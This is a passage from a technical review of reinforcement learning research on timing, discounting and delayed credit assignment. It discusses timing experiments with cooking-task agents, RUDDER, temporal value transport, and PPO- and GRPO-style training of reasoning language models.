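The form of the memory also affected performance. When Kabir and colleagues removed the tuned units and left only the leaky integrators that feed them, the agents did worse in the maze, although the integrators hold the same information in principle. The memory's range of 1 to 1,000 steps included every interval in these tasks. Performance dropped when the researchers chose settings that did not suit the environment.

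These results provide little evidence about discounting. All the agents used a discount factor of 0.98, at which a reward keeps 55% of its value over 30 steps but only 0.2% over 300. Agents with the compressed memory still learned about equally fast at both scales, but they did not have to choose an answer until the interval had ended, when the reward was much closer. Kabir and colleagues point out that exponential discounting breaks timescale invariance. They suggest that power-law discounting might improve the results further, but they did not test this.

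### Ovens without timers

Pednekar, Garrido-Pérez and colleagues (2026) designed the cooking tasks in *Chronocooked* to test whether agents learn durations when they could succeed without learning them. In the fixed-interval version, an agent puts an onion in an oven, and the soup is ready 4 to 24 steps later. Nothing shows how much time has passed. Delivering the soup earns a reward of 1, and trying to take it out early has no effect.

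At γ = 0.99, each step of delay reduces the discounted reward by 1%, so the agent does best by checking the oven constantly. Waiting between checks has no benefit and risks collecting the soup late. Without discounting, the agent would have no reason to hurry as long as it delivered the soup within the 200-step limit. Here discounting encourages the agent to collect the soup on time, but the agent can do this without knowing the cooking time.

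Pednekar and colleagues tested for timing by measuring the *first oven check*, the moment an agent begins the unbroken series of attempts that ends with it taking out the soup. A value of zero means that the agent keeps checking from the start until the soup is ready, while a value close to the cooking time suggests that it has learned the duration.

They compared a network without recurrence, LSTMs, and continuous-time recurrent networks, which are modeled more closely on biological neurons. For three cooking times, the table shows the average step at which the agents first checked the oven.

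| Network | 4 steps | 12 steps | 24 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recurrence | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Continuous-time, 125 units | 2.5 | 7.1 | 18.9 |
| Continuous-time, 256 units | 2.0 | 8.8 | 16.9 |
| LSTM, 125 units | 4.0 | 11.5 | 22.8 |
| LSTM, 256 units | 4.0 | 12.0 | 23.7 |

All of these networks learned to deliver soup, but only the recurrent ones waited for much of the cooking time. The LSTMs waited almost exactly long enough, although the rewards did not require it. They also moved in many different ways while waiting, which suggests that they kept time internally instead of using a fixed routine as a clock. Recurrent networks with only eight units were less reliable, and some runs never learned the task.

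Constant checking does not help in the bisection task. The oven shows when the soup is ready, and the agent must take the soup to one counter after a short cooking time and to another after a long one. The network without recurrence succeeded in 8% of the runs in which it learned to deliver soup. On the same measure, the larger continuous-time networks succeeded in 75% and 94%, and the larger LSTMs in 98% and 100%. Deverett and colleagues' agent without recurrence did much better on its task, possibly because there are many more positions to use as a clock on a wide screen than on a small grid.

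Pednekar and colleagues also looked for human-like timing. As the cooking time increased, the larger recurrent networks chose the "long" counter more often, following an S-shaped curve like people's. But people's timing errors usually grow in proportion to the duration, and none of the networks met all the requirements for this pattern in the fixed-interval task.

The agents also switched from "short" to "long" close to the geometric mean of the two training durations, while people tend to switch close to the arithmetic mean or a little below it. For durations of 4 and 18 steps, the geometric mean is 8.5 and the arithmetic mean is 11, so the agents would classify more of the intermediate durations as long. The human results came from 148 earlier experiments, not from people doing the cooking tasks. Differing from people does not mean the agents failed at timing, since a program that counted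 steps perfectly would not make human-like errors either.

In further tests, the agents had to learn new durations one at a time. In one test, each of five oven signals stood for a different cooking time, and the agent had to take out the soup within a range of acceptable times. Within the training limit, 83% of runs with continuous-time networks learned all five, compared with 42% of runs with LSTMs. When the agents had to sort soup into four categories by cooking time, 44% of runs with continuous-time networks succeeded, compared with 19% of runs with LSTMs.

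When the agent had to take out the soup on exactly the right step, no continuous-time network learned even one duration, while 63% of LSTM runs learned at least one and moved on to a second. The continuous-time networks adapted best to new durations only when approximate timing was enough.

Both types of network also needed much more training to add durations. Among runs that learned all five approximate durations, the fifth took a median of 20 times as much training as the fourth for continuous-time networks, and 33 times as much for LSTMs. If the agents had learned a general method of timing, the fifth should have taken no longer than the fourth. Pednekar and colleagues did not include a built-in memory like the one Kabir and colleagues used, so it is not known whether one would have reduced the training needed.

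### Giving the agent a clock

A simpler solution is to tell the agent how much time is left. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the benefit with a task that lasts a fixed number of steps. The agent starts in a safe state, where it can stay without reward or jump into a trap for a reward of 1. It then receives a reward of −1 on every remaining step. The best plan is to jump on the last step, but an agent that cannot see the time doesn't know when that is, so the best it can do is never jump.

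Once the state includes the remaining time, ordinary discounted values are enough for the agent to time its jump. With two steps left, jumping now is worth 1 − γ, because the penalty comes one step after the reward. Waiting and jumping on the last step is worth γ. At γ = 0.99, these values are 0.01 and 0.99, so the agent waits.

The same task shows how discounting can cause bad timing. At γ = 0.4, jumping early is worth 0.6 and waiting is worth 0.4. In a ten-step trial, the agent would jump immediately and finish with a total of −8 instead of 1. It already has exact information about the time left, so a better memory would not help. However, the agent makes this mistake only if γ is below 0.5, far lower than the values designers normally use.

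Pardo and colleagues also gave a standard reinforcement learning program the remaining time as an input on 19 simulated control tasks, most of them limited to 1,000 steps. At γ = 0.99, the program without this input often did as well at first but improved less later, as it began to reach the time limit more often. At γ = 1, the program without the input often became unstable, and adding the input made a bigger difference.

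Less discounting made the lack of a clock more harmful. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 on every step that it stays upright. Without discounting, the return is 1,000 with 1,000 steps left and 500 with 500 steps left. An agent without a clock has to learn a single value for both situations. At γ = 0.99, the two returns are about 100 and 99, so a single value is nearly right for both.

With a clock, agents could also change their behavior near the end of a trial. A one-legged robot learned to leap forward just before time ran out, because the fall afterwards no longer mattered. In another task, a car stuck in a queue could overtake but might crash, and the agent learned to use the time and distance left to decide when to take the risk.

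Giving an agent the time does not teach it to measure time, and the clock has to track the interval the agent needs to time. An agent that knows a trial ends in 50 steps can work out how long ago a tone sounded only if it remembers what the clock showed then.

Agents with a suitable clock can also learn to wait without repeatedly observing their environment. Watson, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Let it Cook*, gave agents in simulated kitchens the number of steps left until the soup or coffee was ready. The agents could commit to a long wait, such as 15 steps, without observing anything during it. Training minimized the number of decisions as long as this did not reduce the task reward. In some environments, the agents spent over half of the task waiting. Watson and colleagues did not discount rewards, but they did not test a discounted version for comparison, and the agents did not have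 to estimate the remaining time themselves. Jia and Chen (2025), in *Time-Aware Policy Learning for Adaptive and Punctual Robot Control*, also use reinforcement learning to train robots that receive information about time as an input.

### Timing without rewards or discounting

Robots that learn without discounting can also time poorly, so removing discounting does not remove the need for a record of elapsed time. In *Physical Time as a Missing Dimension of Robot Policy Memory Dynamics*, Liang, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained robots to imitate demonstrations, with no rewards or values. One simulated task required the robot to hold down a button for 3 to 3.5 seconds, and programs without memory never succeeded.

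An ordinary memory may also count observations instead of seconds. Liang and colleagues trained a recurrent program with ten observations per second, and it succeeded in 43% of attempts at the button task. With five observations per second, its success rate fell to 5%. Adding the time between observations to its input hardly helped, perhaps because that time had always been 0.1 seconds in training, so the program could not learn what other values meant.

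Their own method builds the passage of time into the memory. If Δ seconds have passed since the last observation, each memory unit changes according to

new activity = e^(−Δ/τ) × old activity + (1 − e^(−Δ/τ)) × target activity

The network computes the target and the time constant τ from its observations and memory. At τ = 2 seconds, a unit keeps 95% of its old activity after 0.1 seconds and 90% after 0.2 seconds. One update of 0.2 seconds therefore has the same effect as two of 0.1 seconds if the target and τ stay the same.

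This program succeeded in 88% of attempts with ten observations per second and 95% with five. When the researchers set every interval given to the program to 0.1 seconds, its success rate with five observations per second fell below 1%. They also halved or doubled the intervals without changing the robot's actual speed. The robot released the button later when the intervals were halved and earlier when they were doubled, so its actions depended directly on the measured time. *Chronos Policy* (2026) describes a related method that makes robots less sensitive to delays and changes in the observation rate by giving them the times of their observations and planned actions.

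Liang and colleagues also tested a real robot, which had to dip a tea infuser in water and remove it after 2.5 to 3.5 seconds. Adding their memory to two existing control programs raised one program's success rate from 15% to 65% and the other's from 25% to 75%, with 20 attempts per program. The original programs had no lasting memory, so the experiment shows that having one helps, but not that it has to run on measured time.

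## Whether explicit delays improve credit assignment in artificial agents

An agent that remembers when events happened can time its actions, but it may still not know which events led to a later reward. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) distinguishes the ability to keep information until it is useful from the ability to trace a delayed result back to its cause. In *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value*, Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018) built two tasks that show the difference.

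In Passive Visual Match, the agent starts in front of a colored square. It then spends 30 seconds (450 steps) in another room collecting apples for small rewards. Finally, it earns 10 points if it picks the matching square out of four. An agent with an external memory solved the task at γ = 0.96, an effective horizon of only 25 steps. It had to recall the color from before the apple phase, but it chose a square just before the reward. Varying the apple phase from 0 to 60 seconds hardly changed how much training the agent needed.

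In Active Visual Match, the agent has to search a two-room maze for the square. Finding it earns no immediate reward and helps the agent only after the apple-collecting phase. On this task, the same agent did little better than guessing.

### How the signal disappears

Discounting accounts for part of the failure. The table shows what the final 10 points are worth 450 steps earlier.

| Discount factor | Weight after 450 steps | Worth of the 10 points |
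|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | 0.00000001 | 0.0000001 |
| 0.99 | 0.011 | 0.11 |
| 0.998 | 0.41 | 4.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 10 |

A γ close to 1 preserves the signal, but also the noise from the apples. In the main version of the task, the rewards from the apple phase had a variance of 630, or a standard deviation of about 25 points. If a wrong choice earns nothing, guessing among four squares is worth 2.5 points on average, so finding the square beforehand adds 7.5. The agent would need about 90 episodes with the square and 90 without it for that difference to be twice its standard error. It also has to work out which of its many small movements led to the square.

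Hung and colleagues express the problem as a signal-to-noise ratio for the updates to the policy:

(average update)² / (C × variance of the apple rewards + variance without apples)

C does not depend on the rewards. Once the apples dominate, quadrupling the variance requires about four times as much data. When the apples were worth nothing, agents with γ near 1 learned the task. When they were worth one point each, an agent with γ = 0.998 learned slowly, and when they were worth five, every standard agent failed.

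TD learning usually benefits when trajectories share states, but it benefits little here. An agent that has seen the square must be in a different state from one that has not, or its values could not depend on whether it saw the square. The two kinds of trajectory therefore share no states during the apple phase.

### Carrying value back through memory

Hung and colleagues' solution, *temporal value transport*, uses the agent's memory to assign credit across the apple phase. The agent stores a compressed description of every step. At each later step, it compares a query with all the stored descriptions and gives closer matches larger attention weights. It learns to retrieve the descriptions that help it predict its reward. When it faces the four squares, it retrieves those from the moments when it was looking at the colored square in the maze.

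When a retrieval is strong enough, the program adds part of the current value estimate to the rewards of the steps it retrieved. For an earlier step t and a retrieval at step t′, the change is

reward at t ← reward at t + α × w(t) × V(t′ + 1)

where w(t) is the attention weight on step t and α is a constant that plays the part of a discount. If α is 0.9, the value estimate is 8 and half of the attention falls on one step in the maze, that step gains 0.9 × 0.5 × 8 = 3.6 points. Ordinary discounted learning then treats the 3.6 points as if the agent had received them there.

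The formula doesn't include the size of the delay, so the step would gain 3.6 points whether it lay 450 or 4,500 steps back. The program checks only that the memory is older than the effective horizon, since TD learning already covers the recent past. Like ANCCR, the method looks back from an important event to what came before it, though a retrieval, rather than a reward, triggers the search.

With this addition, the agent learned to seek out the square, even when the apple phase lasted 60 seconds. It also learned Key-to-Door, in which it must pick up a key before the apple phase to open a door afterward. A plain LSTM agent with γ = 1 could learn that task, but only when the apple rewards varied little. In a longer version, a key opened a door to a room with a colored square, and the agent had to match that square after another apple phase. The added mechanism passed value back from the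 final choice to the square, and from there to the key.

The agent still has to pick up the key by chance a few times before it has anything to learn from. The added rewards can also mislead it, because remembering an event can help predict a reward that the event did not cause. On ordinary tasks that did not need long-range credit assignment, the agent with value transport generally matched the same agent without it, but did slightly worse on one.

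### Moving the reward to the step that made it predictable

*Return decomposition* changes the rewards without relying on memory retrieval. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, train an LSTM on finished episodes to predict the total reward of the whole episode from the part seen so far. Each step then receives as its new reward the change in that prediction:

new reward at step t = prediction after step t − prediction after step t − 1

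In one version of Key-to-Door, the treasure behind the door is worth 10 points. If the agent picks up the key in a fifth of the episodes and gets the treasure in 90% of those, the LSTM should start by predicting 1.8 points. When the agent takes the key, the prediction rises to 9, so that step gets a reward of 7.2. The prediction stays at 9 on the way to the door, then rises to 10 when the agent reaches the treasure, so that step gets the last point. If the agent walks past the key, the prediction falls to 0 and that step gets −1.8. An unexpected apple raises the prediction when the agent finds it, so its reward goes to that step and not to the key.

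The changes add up to the final prediction, and the program adds any remaining error to the reward at the end. Every episode therefore keeps its original total reward, and the best policy stays the same. Arjona-Medina and colleagues point out that temporal value transport does not guarantee this, because it adds rewards without removing any.

These new rewards are closely related to TD errors. A prediction of the episode's total is the reward so far plus the value of the current state, so at γ = 1 its change from one step to the next is

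r + V(s′) − V(s)

which is the TD error. RUDDER differs in how it learns the predictions. It compares each of them with the return that actually followed, as Monte Carlo learning does, so news of the reward does not have to travel through a chain of estimates.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues argue that TD learning needs exponentially more updates as the delay grows, but this depends on the learning rate. In a chain of ten states with one reward at the end and no discounting, a fixed rate of 0.5 brings the first state's value halfway to the correct value in 19 trials, and the number of trials needed grows roughly in proportion to the length of the chain. If the rate instead shrinks as one over the number of visits, getting halfway takes thousands of trials, and the number needed grows exponentially with the length of the chain.

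RUDDER learned faster than TD(λ) with λ = 0.9 on three small tasks built to have delayed rewards, and its lead grew with the delay. It also beat Monte Carlo learning on the two tasks where the researchers compared them. Arjona-Medina and colleagues then added RUDDER to *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), a widely used method that improves a policy in small steps and judges actions with a learned value, and compared it with plain PPO on 52 Atari games. RUDDER had the higher final score on 29 games and plain PPO on 23, a difference that could be due to chance. The clearest gains were on four games, including Bowling, that the researchers had picked out for their delayed rewards. They acknowledge that RUDDER may not help when rewards come promptly, that very long sequences are a problem for the LSTM, and that errors in its predictions can create false rewards.

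Later programs simplified the method. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes some that learn a reward for each step so that the rewards' sum matches the return, and others that spread the return evenly over all the steps.

### Recent tests on delayed rewards

Selvakumar (2026), in *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking*, retested RUDDER on a task about repairing watches. The agent sees one of four brands and decides whether to repair the watch. For the next 50 steps, its actions have no effect, while random transport problems add to its costs. It learns what a repaired watch earned only after those steps. RUDDER needed an average of 3,327 episodes before 95% of its decisions were correct.

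Selvakumar's own program needed 1,532. It counts how often each part of the state changes after each action and uses a statistical test to find the parts that the agent controls. It then averages the returns for each brand and decision, ignoring the transport problems in the state. In all 20 runs it correctly found that the agent controlled only whether the watch was repaired. This is Monte Carlo learning with a well-chosen state. The task suits this method because it has two actions, a state of five numbers and a single decision that matters. Selvakumar did not include an ordinary TD learner.

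*Look Back* (Kim, Abbasov and colleagues, 2026) did include PPO. Its method deals with noise by estimating what would have happened if the agent had acted differently but had the same luck. If an agent without the key finished with 37 points from apples, a good model would predict 47 points for the same episode with the key. The difference is exactly 10 because both totals include the same apples, whereas two independent episodes would also differ in their apples. In a noisy one-step task, using the same luck made the policy updates up to 50 times less variable.

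On a simplified Key-to-Door task with unrelated rewards along the way, PPO succeeded in 98.1% of episodes after about two million steps of experience, and the best version of Kim and colleagues' new method succeeded in 98.2%. Some programs designed for credit assignment had success rates of only 40% and 13%. But the episodes lasted only 43 steps. At γ = 0.99, a reward 43 steps away keeps 65% of its value, compared with about 1% after the 450 steps of Hung and colleagues' apple phase.

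Kim and colleagues' method was clearly better when several delayed results overlapped. In a task with five contexts, the agent chose between two objects in one context and saw the result only when it returned there, after making other choices elsewhere. The new method succeeded almost every time and beat PPO. A program that compared simulations with independent random events reached 82%. An ordinary TD agent can therefore handle a moderate delay with distractions, and additional mechanisms help more when the agent has to match many results with many decisions.

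The extra components also have drawbacks. In Key-to-Door, the learned model was trained on pairs of outcomes with the same random events, which normally require a simulator. In a video game, where a model was learned from ordinary recordings, training the policy with that model took about ten times as long as training it with the simulator.

### Agents that choose their horizon

The methods so far leave the discount factor alone and change which steps get the reward. Samiei and colleagues try to find the right discount factor for the situation. Their agent learns action values with ten discount factors, from 0.5 to 1. Most of the effective horizons are double the one before, from 2 steps to 512, and the last is infinite. A small network looks at the state and gives each set of values a weight. The agent acts on the weighted average:

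Q(s, a) = w₁(s)Q₁(s, a) + w₂(s)Q₂(s, a) + … + w₁₀(s)Q₁₀(s, a)

The weights on the value estimates add up to 1. The network learns them from the TD error of the weighted average, computed with γ = 1 because the aim is to maximise the undiscounted total reward. For example, if a short-sighted estimate is 4, a far-sighted one is 8 and the weights are equal, the average is 6. If the next step gives a target of 7, the error is +1, and the network shifts weight towards the far-sighted estimate.

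Samiei and colleagues first tested single discount factors in MiniGrid, a set of simple grid worlds. When the agent had to collect 40 rewards scattered over a grid, horizons of 16 to 32 steps worked best. When it had to reach one distant goal and avoid lava, horizons from 32 to 512 steps worked well. When a jackpot that disappeared after 2,116 steps was combined with eight small rewards, a horizon of 128 steps worked best. Agents were scored on total undiscounted reward, which γ = 1 matches exactly, but γ = 1 was never the best choice. Discounting helped in these tests because it made learning easier, not because early rewards were worth more.

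The combined agent then did the three tasks in sequence, for 4,000 episodes each. Over ten runs, it collected between 36 and 40 of the 40 available points. It always learned to reach the jackpot but often missed some of the small rewards. In the third task, the weights favored one of the better discount factors in four runs but worse ones in five.

The training signal may not measure what the agent needs. If the values for γ = 1 were exact, their undiscounted TD error would be zero, and training would favor them. The network gave more weight to shorter horizons instead, probably because the values for γ = 1 were still inaccurate. In that case the weights reflect how well the agent has learned each set of values so far, as well as how far ahead the task requires it to predict.

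Other limits are more practical. The agent used tables, not neural networks. At each change of task, the researchers reset the exploration rate and set a learning rate suited to the new task, so the agent did not have to notice the change by itself. In the tests of single discount factors, the state contained only the agent's position and direction, not the time left before the jackpot disappeared or which rewards had been collected. A horizon that works well with such a state might not be best with a complete one. Samiei and colleagues did not compare their agent with other programs that adapt their discounting.

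### Language models trained without discounting

The largest use of delayed rewards is now in training language models to reason. A model writes one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time, often producing thousands of tokens of reasoning before its answer. A program then checks the answer, and the reward usually comes only at the end. Each token is an action, and the state is all the text so far, which also shows how many steps have passed.

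*RREDCoT* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) describes *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO) as the most popular method. The model answers the same question several times, and GRPO compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0 and four of 16 answers are correct, the average is 0.25. Every token in a correct answer then gets a score of +0.75 and every token in a wrong one gets −0.25, before some rescaling. Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely.

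Ielanskyi and colleagues classify this as a Monte Carlo method. It does not bootstrap, and researchers normally set γ to 1. The group's average estimates the value of the question before the model has written anything, but not the value at any later point, so a useful step and a pointless one in the same answer get the same score.

GRPO works partly because its setting avoids the problems of Key-to-Door. Answers end, so the return is finite without discounting. No unrelated rewards arrive along the way, and the model can retry the same question as often as the designer likes. It also starts with enough knowledge to get some answers right. A mouse, or a robot in a changing environment, has few of these advantages.

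### Learned values over long answers

PPO estimates a value at every token, which should make credit assignment more precise. When Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) applied PPO's usual settings to competition mathematics in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, the model's answers became shorter and its score fell. They found two causes, both in the value estimates.

Answers shrank partly because of how the value network was initialized. Designers often start with a network trained to score complete answers, which gives low scores to unfinished text. Its estimates therefore rise as an answer continues, whether or not the reasoning is good. This rise produces positive TD errors that add up most for early tokens, so training favored the beginnings of answers over the reasoning that followed.

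The other cause was λ. PPO scores a token by adding up the TD errors from there onwards, with weights

1, γλ, (γλ)², (γλ)³, …

Even at γ = 1, the usual λ of 0.95 reduces the weight on the final reward to 0.006 after 100 tokens and to practically zero after 1,000. The reward then affects early value estimates only through a long chain of other estimates. In principle, λ does not change the values that TD learning converges to, whereas γ does. But in a training run of limited length, a low λ can keep the reward from reaching the early tokens just as effectively as a low γ.

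Yuan and colleagues first trained the value network on complete returns from a fixed policy. In the main training, they used λ = 1 for the value network, which is Monte Carlo learning, and λ = 0.95 for the policy. With answers of up to about 16,000 tokens, this method scored 48.8% on problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, compared with 38.9% for GRPO.

Another experiment varied only the policy's λ, with shorter answers. The scores were 34.3% at 0.9, 41.3% at 0.95, 41.9% at 0.99 and 29.4% at 1. At λ = 1, each token's credit is the final reward minus the current value estimate. With a lower λ, the credit depends more on how the estimates change over the next tokens. Using TD errors to assign credit still helped, even though the value estimates came from Monte Carlo learning.

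Another group at the same company, ByteDance, including some of the same researchers, developed the method further. *VAPO* (2025) adjusts λ to the length l of each answer:

λ = 1 − 1/(0.05 × l)

This gives 0.8 for an answer of 100 tokens, 0.98 for 1,000 and 0.998 for 10,000. The weights always add up to 5% of the answer's length, so the policy's horizon grows in proportion to that length. The aim resembles timescale invariance, but applied to how far credit reaches rather than to a memory of elapsed time.

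The table shows average scores on the same examination, for models trained from the same 32-billion-parameter base. DAPO is a refined version of GRPO.

| Method | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| PPO with its usual settings | 5 |
| GRPO | 47 |
| DAPO | 50 |
| VAPO | 60 |
| VAPO without initial training of the values | 11 |
| VAPO with one λ for policy and values | 33 |
| VAPO with a fixed λ for the policy | 45 |
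| VAPO without extra imitation of correct answers | 54 |

The low scores in the middle of the table show how badly poor values can harm training, but not that good values account for VAPO's entire ten-point lead over DAPO. Extra training on the model's own correct answers does not involve value estimates, and without it the lead was only four points. *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of VAPO* (2025) also raises the question of how accurate a learned value can be for a partly finished argument.

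These results show that reinforcement learning over thousands of steps needs neither discounting nor values trained by bootstrapping, at least when episodes end and the learner can repeat them from the same start. TD errors still have a role, because a value learned from complete returns can show where an answer improved or went wrong if it is accurate.

### Credit for single steps in long tasks

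Several recent methods divide credit among the parts of an answer without training a separate value network. Ielanskyi and colleagues apply RUDDER's idea with the language model itself as the predictor. They split the reasoning into segments and, after each one, measure the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. Each segment's credit is the change in that probability, so if it goes from 0.1 to 0.1, then to 0.6 and 0.7, the three segments receive 0, 0.5 and 0.1. A second term does the same for a written reference solution. The model doesn't have to generate extra text, but the method needs the reference solution and undervalues reasoning that reaches the right answer by a different route.

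*What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (2026) scores the progress so far at every turn of a conversation and rewards the change in score from one turn to the next. With γ = 1, the intermediate scores cancel when these changes are added up, so the total reward is unchanged. Training then uses PPO with a learned value function, so the method combines reward redistribution with TD errors.

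Credit assignment is harder for agents that use software, because most of their actions only look something up. Selvakumar tested a second program on AppWorld, a benchmark in which a language model completes tasks by calling tools. The program gives extra credit to turns that changed something, especially when the resulting text resembles the final outcome. As in temporal value transport, the credit depends on similarity, not on the delay. In the last round of training, the agent succeeded in 22 of 48 attempts, compared with 17 of 48 for an agent that gave every token equal credit. Each agent was trained only once, so the difference could easily be chance. Selvakumar also describes a different program, G2PO, which combines the states from many attempts into one graph and computes TD errors on it. This restores the shared states that make TD learning efficient.

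Looking further ahead when assigning credit can matter more than calculating the credit precisely. *VitaBench* (2026) tests how agents manage stored memories over many episodes, where the benefit of saving something may come much later. An agent trained on the full future effects of its choices scored 208, but the score fell to 56 when the training counted only the next episode. A rough estimate of the effects over the full horizon, based on three simulated continuations at the half of the decision points that mattered most, was enough to score 216.

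### The comparison still missing

None of these experiments tested whether an explicit timeline improves an agent's credit assignment. It might help in a task like Key-to-Door, where picking up the key changes the expected reward only at the delay when the agent reaches the door. A single value combines that change with all the noise from the apples. A timeline separates rewards by delay, so the agent could compare episodes with and without the key at that one delay, where there are no apples. A ten-point difference would then be detectable after a few episodes instead of dozens.

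A learner with many discount factors has similar information in principle, but to isolate a reward 450 steps away it would have to invert the Laplace transform, and the inversion blurs distant rewards. Fixed-horizon TD avoids the inversion, but information about the door would still have to pass through hundreds of estimates. N-step targets reduce the number of estimates but include the apples in the total again. These predictions follow from the mathematics, and none of the work described here tests the methods against each other.

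The existing results cannot be combined to settle the question. Hung and colleagues used long delays and noisy distractions but did not test many discount factors or a timeline. Samiei and colleagues compared discount factors on tasks without a distracting phase. Park and colleagues' robot tasks needed thousands of steps but had no unrelated rewards to hide the result. Research on language models has the same problem. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment in that field, says comparing methods is "nearly impossible" because studies use different tasks, base models and training procedures, and it calls for shared tests with equal computing power.

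A fair test would compare four agents with the same observations, memory and total computation, each tuned separately. One would use a single TD value, one many discount factors, one a timeline, and one a single value with longer targets. Equal computation matters because a timeline with one output per step needs 500 outputs to reach a door 500 steps away, while a set of discount factors might need ten and ordinary TD learning needs one. The ordinary TD agent could use the saved computation for a larger network or more training. The length of the apple phase should also vary between episodes. If the door can come at any time between 200 and 800 steps, its reward spreads over the same part of the timeline as the apples, and the agent with the timeline could lose its advantage.
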